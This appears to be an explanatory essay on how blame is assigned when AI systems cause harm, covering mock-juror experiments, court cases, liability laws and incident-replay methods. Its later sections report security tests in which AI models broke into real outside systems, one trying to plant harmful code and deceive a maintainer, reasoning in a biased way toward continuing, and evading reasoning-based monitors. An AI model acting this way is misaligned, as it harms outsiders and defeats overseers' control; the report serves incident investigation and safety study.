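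| How participants reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported them personally | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | The accurate set, out of three | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | "Maximize accuracy", the lowest of seven settings | About 15% |

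Participants who write a rule have to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report every 2 as a 6. Those who use the dial can ask for more profit and leave the method to the program. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, compares this with asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and choosing to ignore how they do it.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Köbis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they analysed the reported numbers instead, but participants who picked a middle setting as a compromise would have inflated those too. Some participants may have welcomed an excuse to cheat, while others may not have realised they were asking for a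 lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected it, but even people who wrote explicit rules were dishonest more often than those who reported for themselves, and the rule-writers could hardly claim not to know what they were asking for.

The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask for more cheating from an AI than from a human helper. In a second task, about declaring income for tax, they intended an AI to declare 82.9% of the income and a human to declare 85.0%. When people could choose whether to delegate, about half used the program, whether the method of instructing it was vague or precise.

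A human helper can still refuse a vague or dishonest request. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models, all from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60% to 95%. People whose helper refuses have to give up or lie themselves, which presumably makes it harder to avoid feeling responsible.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheated because they could more easily go on thinking of themselves as honest. They asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so it is unknown whether the people who used the dial felt less guilty. Observers would probably blame them less, just as observers blamed Henry Brown less when he asked only for money.

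People who configure an AI also write its rules, choose its training examples and set its goals. A company that tells an agent to resolve complaints as cheaply as possible may never have to decide whether the agent should mislead customers. If the agent does mislead them, the managers can truthfully say that nobody told it to, and may believe that they are therefore not to blame.

### Which way the blame goes

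The two predictions about Dana can both be right because they involve different comparisons. In the last of the bank studies, participants who imagined working with an AI took more of the responsibility than those who imagined working with a colleague, but less than other participants gave Jo when Jo worked with an AI. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share of the responsibility, and judging oneself rather than Jo lowered it by a similar amount. Dana may blame herself more than she would if a human technician had deleted the orders, but less than a stranger would blame her.

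People seem most likely to blame themselves when their job includes checking the AI's work and they think the AI has little freedom. The bank studies combined both conditions, so it isn't clear whether either alone is enough. People blame the AI more easily when it carried out the harmful act and they had set only a general goal or style, as with the Tesla. They may also blame it more easily when they had good reason to trust it.

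By these standards, Dana would probably blame the agent, since her request was vague and supervising the agent was not her job. The engineer at the consultancy who removed the confirmation step is harder to predict. Checking the set-up was part of the job, which should encourage self-blame, but the engineer never chose a folder and, like Dana, could attribute the mistake to the agent. Most of these experiments also let participants choose only between a human and an AI. With another person to blame, Dana and the engineer might prefer to blame each other.

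## Where does the blame go when the law cannot hold the AI at fault?

If the wholesaler sued over its lost orders, an American jury could divide the fault among the wholesaler, Dana and the companies, but could not assign any to the agent. Jurors who thought the agent was mainly at fault would have to put that blame elsewhere. Real verdicts don't show where it goes, because the AI is never a party. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 199 American mock jurors could blame the AI at first and then could not.

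### Four lawsuits over $100,000

Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits, which gave the researchers 398 sets of answers. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shares cloned recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them made with AI. A scammer uses one, perhaps not the AI one, to get a ransom from her husband. | 15.6% |
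| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him, ignores its warning to see a doctor, and also fasts on the friend's advice. The fasting damages his kidneys. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The company trains the system on it, and the system later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
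| Data loss | A neighbour's AI system deletes a shop's records from a shared server. | 37.1% |

In the first round, participants answered yes-or-no questions taken from the path model, such as whether the victim could have prevented the harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. In the second round, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, then divided the fault again.

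Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. About a quarter of answers (97 of 389) gave the AI some fault. Most participants never blamed the AI, although the form listed it as one of four parties and nobody had yet told them that it couldn't be at fault.

The jurors who did blame the AI disagreed about how separate it was from the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company too, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but said "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". If the law cannot hold the AI at fault, a juror who thinks the company controls the AI can easily move the AI's share to the company, but one who thinks the company had nothing to do with the deletion has to assign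 that share to someone else.

### Two measures of leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measure it in two ways, because there are two reasonable views of how much blame the company should have received.

Absolute leakage assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share. If *a* is the AI's share in the first round, and Δ is the change in a party's share between the first and second rounds, then:

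absolute leakage = Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = *a* − Δ(company)

The two expressions are equal because the three remaining parties must together gain exactly what the AI loses.

Proportional leakage assumes instead that the AI's share should be spread over the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had. Each party then has an expected share:

expected share = first-round share × 100 / (100 − *a*)

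proportional leakage = (victim's actual share − expected share) + (user's actual share − expected share)

Three jurors in the manuscript case initially assigned the same shares of blame, with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. Redistributing the AI's 15% in proportion to the other shares gives expected shares of about 11.8% for the author, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the editor. The table shows how each juror divided the blame once the AI was excluded.

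| Juror | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| 99 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 33 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Juror 167 gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror 99 scaled up everyone else's share, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Juror 33 took ten points off the company that built the machine and more than doubled the author's share.

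If each defendant owes only its own share and the editor has no money, the author would collect $55,000 under Juror 167's verdict, $47,000 under Juror 99's and $30,000 under Juror 33's.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), going only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10, and to both in 3. The proportional measure excludes two answers that had given the AI all of the fault, because that left nothing to scale up. Both counts ignore very small changes.

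The figures differ so much because many jurors behaved like Juror 99. A juror who thinks no worse of the victim than before still counts as leaking blame on the absolute measure, only because the remaining shares have to add up to 100.

The absolute measure is fairer if the AI is like an employee, because American law generally adds an employee's fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two to get 64%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the whole award. The proportional measure is fairer if the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant. In 1983, a California court divided an insolvent party's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

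Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to either comparison. An AI system seems closer to an employee than to a bankrupt defendant, at least when a company has trained it and put it to work, because a bankrupt defendant is usually a separate wrongdoer whom the other defendants did not control.

The proportional measure is better for finding out whether jurors think worse of the victim or user once they can't blame the AI. By that measure some do, but only in 26 of the 389 answers, or about 7%. Even this may be too high. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these jurors might have changed their answers anyway.

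### What predicts the percentages?

The path model did well at predicting which party would get more fault. The researchers ranked the parties by each juror's yes-or-no answers. A party that had caused the harm by accident ranked higher if the juror said it should have or could have prevented the harm, and higher still if the juror said both. When two such parties had different ranks, the higher one received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. Randomly shuffling each juror's fault percentages among the parties would have produced agreement in about 58%.

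The model did badly at predicting how much blame each party received. Two parties with identical answers to its yes-or-no questions should have received similar shares, but their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The questions don't measure degree. In the wholesaler's case, the model ranks the consultancy, the hosting company and the wholesaler equally, but a jury probably would not.

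The jurors also had more help than real ones get. Each yes-or-no question came with a statement that more or less gave the answer, such as that the company could easily have made its system ask before deleting files. In a real trial, the lawyers would argue at length over whether that was true.

In the data-loss case, which most resembles the wholesaler's, jurors assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault when they could not assign any to the AI. That is a large share for a shop owner who had typed nothing into the AI system, but he had ignored two emails recommending backups.

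Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI did not clearly assign it more fault. The AI's share of fault had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. This is a weak test of Joo's finding that people blame a humanlike AI more, because the questions were about the AI systems that participants use in daily life, not the ones in the lawsuits. Two-thirds of participants also gave those systems the lowest possible rating for feeling pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with fault.

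### When jurors can see the payout

Under some American rules, shifting a single percentage point of fault can decide whether the victim gets anything. Nguyen and colleagues taught about two-thirds of their participants one of four such rules before the third round. The rest learned only rules without such a cutoff, under which the victim's award falls in proportion to the victim's fault and each defendant pays its own share. All participants had a calculator that showed the payout as they typed.

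| Rule | What it does | Estimated change in findings that favour the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 points |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing | +4.7 points |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect the whole award from any defendant with some fault | +0.6 points |
| Modified joint and several liability | The victim can collect the whole award from a defendant with at least 51% | +6.8 points |

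None of these changes was statistically significant individually, but together they come to 3.9 points, which was significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold the juror had learned about, and nine of those favoured the victim. Among participants who had learned no rule, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds.

None of the few jurors who crossed the threshold gave money as the reason. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and called this a "small adjustment" while repeating the earlier explanation word for word. Another raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, now assuming, without any basis in the case, that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe. Alicke's blame validation, in which people reach a verdict first and then adjust the facts to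 fit it, would look much like this.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a company pay, but their data only weakly support this. For the 51% rule, the confidence interval extends to an increase of almost 15 points. Many answers were also far from any threshold, and the researchers reminded participants of their previous percentages, so any change would have looked inconsistent. Evidence from real trials points the other way. Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim in states where doing so would eliminate the award. Those states may differ in other ways, but the jurors were deciding real injury claims.

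The researchers use this conclusion to argue for joint and several liability whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. The author in the manuscript case could then collect $90,000 from the company alone under Juror 167's verdict, $88,000 under Juror 99's and $75,000 under Juror 33's, even if the editor had no money. The rule would mostly protect victims when blame shifts to the user, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. It would also be hard on a small company that was 1% at fault and had a penniless co-defendant, a drawback the researchers acknowledge and accept.

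### A driver and a carmaker

In August 2025 a jury in Miami divided the fault for a crash between a driver and Tesla, which made his car's automated driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

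The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Of about $129 million in total compensation, Tesla owed its third: $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages.

The verdict fits Awad and Levine's finding that people blame the human more when a driver and a car both make mistakes. But it is only one verdict, about a driver who was looking for his phone, and the jurors could blame the company but not the car. McGee is also a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had plenty of control over the car and chose not to use it.

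A share of fault compares one party with another, whereas punitive damages depend on how bad a party's own conduct was. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise gave high ratings on separate scales to both the user who ordered a bank robbery and the careless developer. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment is a fair question, but we can't answer it from McGee's 67% share of the fault. Tesla's supporters nevertheless emphasize the percentages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, stressing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

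Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive award at three times the compensation, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose own brief supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

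### A chatbot and an algorithm

Tesla blamed the driver, but Air Canada came closer to blaming the machine in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about discounted bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

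Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's reading of a thinly explained argument, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. He ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

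The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy on the linked page. This sort of argument could shift blame from an AI to the victim, and some of the mock jurors might have accepted it. Rivers rejected it because customers have no reason to check one part of an airline's website against another. The decision involved a tiny sum and does not bind other courts, but it is a rare example of a tribunal considering and rejecting this defence.

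UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has taken the opposite position, saying that human reviewers made every decision about coverage and that its algorithm was only a clinical guide. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of deceased patients filed in 2023. The families allege that the algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved, and that UnitedHealth kept using it, despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate, because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. The company denies wrongdoing.

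The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower, though it could still be high enough to be a scandal.

Who made the decisions is now also a legal question. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let a claim for breach of contract proceed, because the insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. That case is still going on. UnitedHealth's answer may help it if the reviewers exercised their own judgement. If they nearly always did what the tool suggested, the tool made the decisions in practice, and naming the reviewers as the decision-makers would put them in the crumple zone. The most useful evidence would be how often they departed from the tool's output, and why.

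### Laws against blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

It is unclear how many defendants had tried this defence. The California State Assembly's legislative analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive" and says nobody had tested the defence in court. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had attempted it. Both may be right if developers raised the argument but no court ruled on it.

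TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error, which risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI. The final text, which Public.Law reproduces as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, addresses most of that objection by still letting defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

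That last exception leaves defendants plenty of room to blame other people. If the wholesaler sued in California, the hosting company could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that Dana's request was vague and that the wholesaler had skipped its backups. The law does roughly what the researchers did between their first and second rounds, taking the AI off the list without deciding who gets its share of the blame. The law also applies to users, so if the wholesaler sued Dana, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent chose the folder on its own. She would have to argue that she could not have foreseen the deletion, or that the consultancy was more at fault.

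The Colorado General Assembly went further in 2026, but only for discrimination. Its new act covers software that affects important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and neither can use the software's involvement as a defense.

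A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for. An employer that uses a tool for any other purpose is therefore solely liable, provided the developer gave it the documentation that the act requires. If the developer configured the tool for the employer's purpose, it can't claim that the employer misused it.

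The act also voids any contract that protects a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in the discrimination, so in these cases the two companies can't settle their shares by contract in the way Nguyen and colleagues assumed. Under the act, courts can't put any fault on the person who suffered the discrimination unless existing law already allows it.

Colorado's lawmakers seem to have expected arguments like UnitedHealth's, though this provision would not decide that dispute because it is not about discrimination. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the act can cover a tool even if it only guides or assists a decision, as long as its output makes a real difference to the outcome.

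The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that Colorado never put into practice. Draft rules from October 2026 keep that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have too little time to prepare. The attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise Crenshaw thinks is too vague to rely on. It covers only the attorney general's own enforcement and would not stop a rejected job applicant from suing for discrimination.

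The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more to prevent leakage than either American law. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to show that the system was defective but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues want the same rule for careless deployers and users in the United States.

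Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing out that a third party, such as a careless user, contributed to the harm. It can still seek a reduction by arguing that the injured person was partly to blame.

The directive would not help the wholesaler in any case, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Somebody whose own AI agent deleted her family photographs might have a claim, but a company that lost a folder of furniture orders would have to rely on its contracts or prove that somebody had been negligent.

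## How can investigators tell whether the model or its set-up failed?

To prove that somebody was negligent, the wholesaler would have to find out why its orders disappeared. An investigator could rerun that Monday's events with one thing changed. If the orders survive when the confirmation step is restored, the missing step helped to cause the loss. If they also survive when the step is left off but another laboratory's model is swapped in, the original model helped to cause it too. Courts use a version of this counterfactual test when they ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

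### Running the failure again

An investigator can load the log up to the moment before the deletion, change one detail and run the same model from there, hundreds of times if necessary. This works because a language model normally has no memory of an earlier run unless someone gives it the log. Nobody can repeat a human mistake that exactly. Dana, for example, would retype her request knowing what followed. The method requires a complete log, access to the same version of the model, and a stand-in for the outside world, usually a second AI model that generates the server's replies.

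The investigator needs many reruns because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may act differently each time. Suppose the agent would pick the wrong folder in 30% of reruns with nothing changed. A single rerun with a new safeguard would then have a 70% chance of avoiding the error even if the safeguard did nothing. Twenty-five reruns without a failure are much better evidence, but an agent that still failed 11% of the time would produce such a series about once in 20 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool that keeps rerunning a test until the result settles.

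Anthropic has already drawn too much comfort from a single run. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described security tests in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. One of them, an internal research model, eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed the log from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others. If the chance of stopping stayed the same for every further ten actions, half of the runs would have stopped within about 120 actions. But a model that has carried on once may be more likely to carry on again, and Anthropic does not know whether it is.

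### Several causes at once

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two safeguards fail together. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that deals with this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that one would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If changing the factor alone would have prevented the outcome, *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If the factor could not have mattered whatever else changed, the responsibility is 0. In one of their examples, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. A single voter could make no difference until five others had switched sides, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

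In two versions of the wholesaler's loss, the agent picks the live orders, its permission covers every folder on the server, and nobody reviews what it does.

In the single-route version, every deletion needs permission and then has to pass a reviewer, if there is one. The orders would have survived if the agent had picked another folder, if its permission had been narrower, or if somebody had been reviewing.

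In the two-route version, an agent with a broad permission deletes folders itself, without review. An agent with a narrow permission has to file a request, which goes through automatically if nobody checks it. Narrowing the permission alone would not have saved the orders, because the request would have gone through unchecked. Adding a reviewer alone would not have saved them either, because the agent could delete the folders without filing a request. Both changes together would have saved them, so *k* is 1 for each of these flaws.

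| Factor | Responsibility, single route | Responsibility, two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the wrong folder | 1 | 1 |
| Broad permission | 1 | 1/2 |
| Missing review | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

An investigator who tested one change at a time in the two-route version would rule out the permission, then the missing review, and wrongly conclude that only the agent was at fault. Sloppy set-ups often have several flaws, each enough to allow the failure on its own, so this mistake will tend to favour whoever configured the system.

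Neither total is 1, and the measure doesn't require it to be. A jury that had to divide 100% would need to scale these figures down.

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the responsibility it could have expected to bear, given what it knew before it acted. To calculate this, investigators work out the party's responsibility in each situation it thought possible, then average the results, weighted by how likely the party thought each situation was. If the engineer who granted the broad permission thought there was a 10% chance that the agent would pick the wrong folder, the engineer's responsibility in that situation gets a weight of 0.1.

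| What the engineer thought about the review | Blame, single route | Blame, two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to be in place | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.09 |
| Certainly missing | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 |

In the single-route version, knowing that nobody was reviewing makes the engineer five times as blameworthy, which seems right. In the two-route version, the same knowledge nearly halves the blame, though most people would surely think worse of an engineer who widened the permission knowing that nobody was watching. The measure counts only the difference the engineer could expect to make and leaves out what the job required. It can be calculated from what the engineer ought to have known instead of what the engineer knew, but that still leaves out the obligation, which the path model treats as a separate question. The measure is better understood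 as one of foreseeable causal responsibility than of blame.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's investigation shows how much investigators can settle by replaying incidents, and how replays can change their verdict. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents. Each model had been assigned to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network and told that it had no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside contractor, was misconfigured, which left the connection open.

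In July, when Anthropic knew of three of the incidents, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself doesn't behave as its developer intends. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, as their instructions had told them, and Anthropic treated this reasoning as genuine.

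Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It had since replayed the logs with edits, and the table shows some of the results for two of the models.

| Model | Edit to the log | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
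|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23% |
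| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model forbidding access | 0% |

If Mythos 5 had acted only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, it should have gone ahead less often when it saw signs that the internet was real. In reruns with such signs, it noted 88% of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, while during the run the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

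Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Proof that the company existed therefore didn't change its behaviour, but a notice refusing permission did. The figures for Opus 4.7 count any contact with the real system, including reading public pages. Only about 2% of reruns went beyond reading with the notice in place, compared with 21% without it.

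Some replays suggest that the set-up contributed to the failure. The internal research model had looked for other targets after its assigned one automatically shut down. In replays where Anthropic added an instruction saying the model could abandon a task that had become impossible, it gave up within four turns every time. In the incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, the model did try to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken.

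Anthropic also reran the same logs with different models. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But from the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. A model can therefore look safe or reckless depending on which log an investigator chooses.

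Anthropic attributes the access itself to the set-up, and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. It attributes what the models did with that access to biased reasoning and recklessness. These findings don't compete. In Chockler and Halpern's terms the open connection has a responsibility of 1, and Mythos 5's tendencies come close to it, since other models in its place usually stopped. ("Usually" is a complication, because the formula assumes that each set of circumstances has a single outcome.)

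Replays cannot show whose job it was to prevent the harm, however. None of the original instructions said which systems were off limits. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with none without the reminder. One could conclude that the people who wrote the instructions left out something vital, or that a model should not need to be told to leave strangers' computers alone, particularly as the reminder worked only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The choice between these conclusions depends on how much care one thinks a developer owes and how much it may expect of its model.

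Anthropic was judging its own model, and partly its contractor, in tests it had commissioned. A misconfiguration is easy to fix and the contractor shares the blame for it, whereas recklessness would be a flaw in the product Anthropic sells. Anthropic's change of mind went against its interests, which makes it more believable. Anthropic has also published the log of the Mythos 5 run and given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the logs and to Anthropic staff for a separate investigation. Reruns like these could have settled much of the argument over Kiro and the AWS outage.

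Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this method. The replays start partway through a log that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it, and AI models classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edits more than any single percentage.

### Tests that were online on purpose

AISI gave the models internet access deliberately and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so it could not blame its own incident on a misconfigured connection. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July. In 10 of them, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

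AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

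In October, AISI (2026) examined the model itself in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They started from the summary Mythos 5 had made of its own work just before the harmful step, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another AI model simulating the internet.

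Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers paused to ask it about the attack, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is worrying for such a clear instruction.

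The "continued" category is slightly broad because it includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The reruns also began after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan. However, the model's original summary had called real people "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues removed such language from every rerun, so that wording can't explain why the model continued.

Across the ten models tested, 42% of the reruns continued the attack, but none of those with Opus 5.5 did. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. The set-up was therefore much more dangerous with some models than with others.

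That comparison is harder to interpret than it looks, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Changing the model therefore also changes whether it takes the replay for real, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement in newer models is due to better conduct and how much to suspicion.

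AISI was judging another organisation's product after an accident that its own choices had made possible, so it had a motive to find fault with the model. Its October investigation deliberately leaves out the set-up, so someone who read only that would get a lopsided picture. But Anthropic had the opposite motive, and in its own incidents it had already found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also describes the model's behaviour in AISI's tests as concerning, and accepts that its actions went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The two organisations discussed their findings on AISI's incident as they worked, so their assessments of it are not fully independent. Anthropic's Opus 5 also simulated the environment and classified the results for AISI, so a Claude model was grading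 itself and other Claude models. AISI is sharing the logs with METR for an outside review.

Saying that the model failed doesn't identify which of its developer's decisions went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, sound or not, but they had no access to the training. Anthropic did, but could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own incidents.

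Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, looks at the set-up instead. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he notes that Anthropic's tests were online by accident and AISI's on purpose, and argues that the common factor was a lack of monitoring. Anthropic has partly tested this idea on its own incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Whether monitoring would have helped therefore depends on the type used, and a bad enough model can defeat some types.

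### Finding the faulty agent automatically

In those incidents, investigators at least knew which model had acted. But many systems divide a job among several agents, so that one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When the final answer is wrong, investigators have to work out which agent made the mistake and at which step.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify what caused a failure. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had people label the agent and step responsible. They defined the responsible step as the earliest one at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned failure into success.

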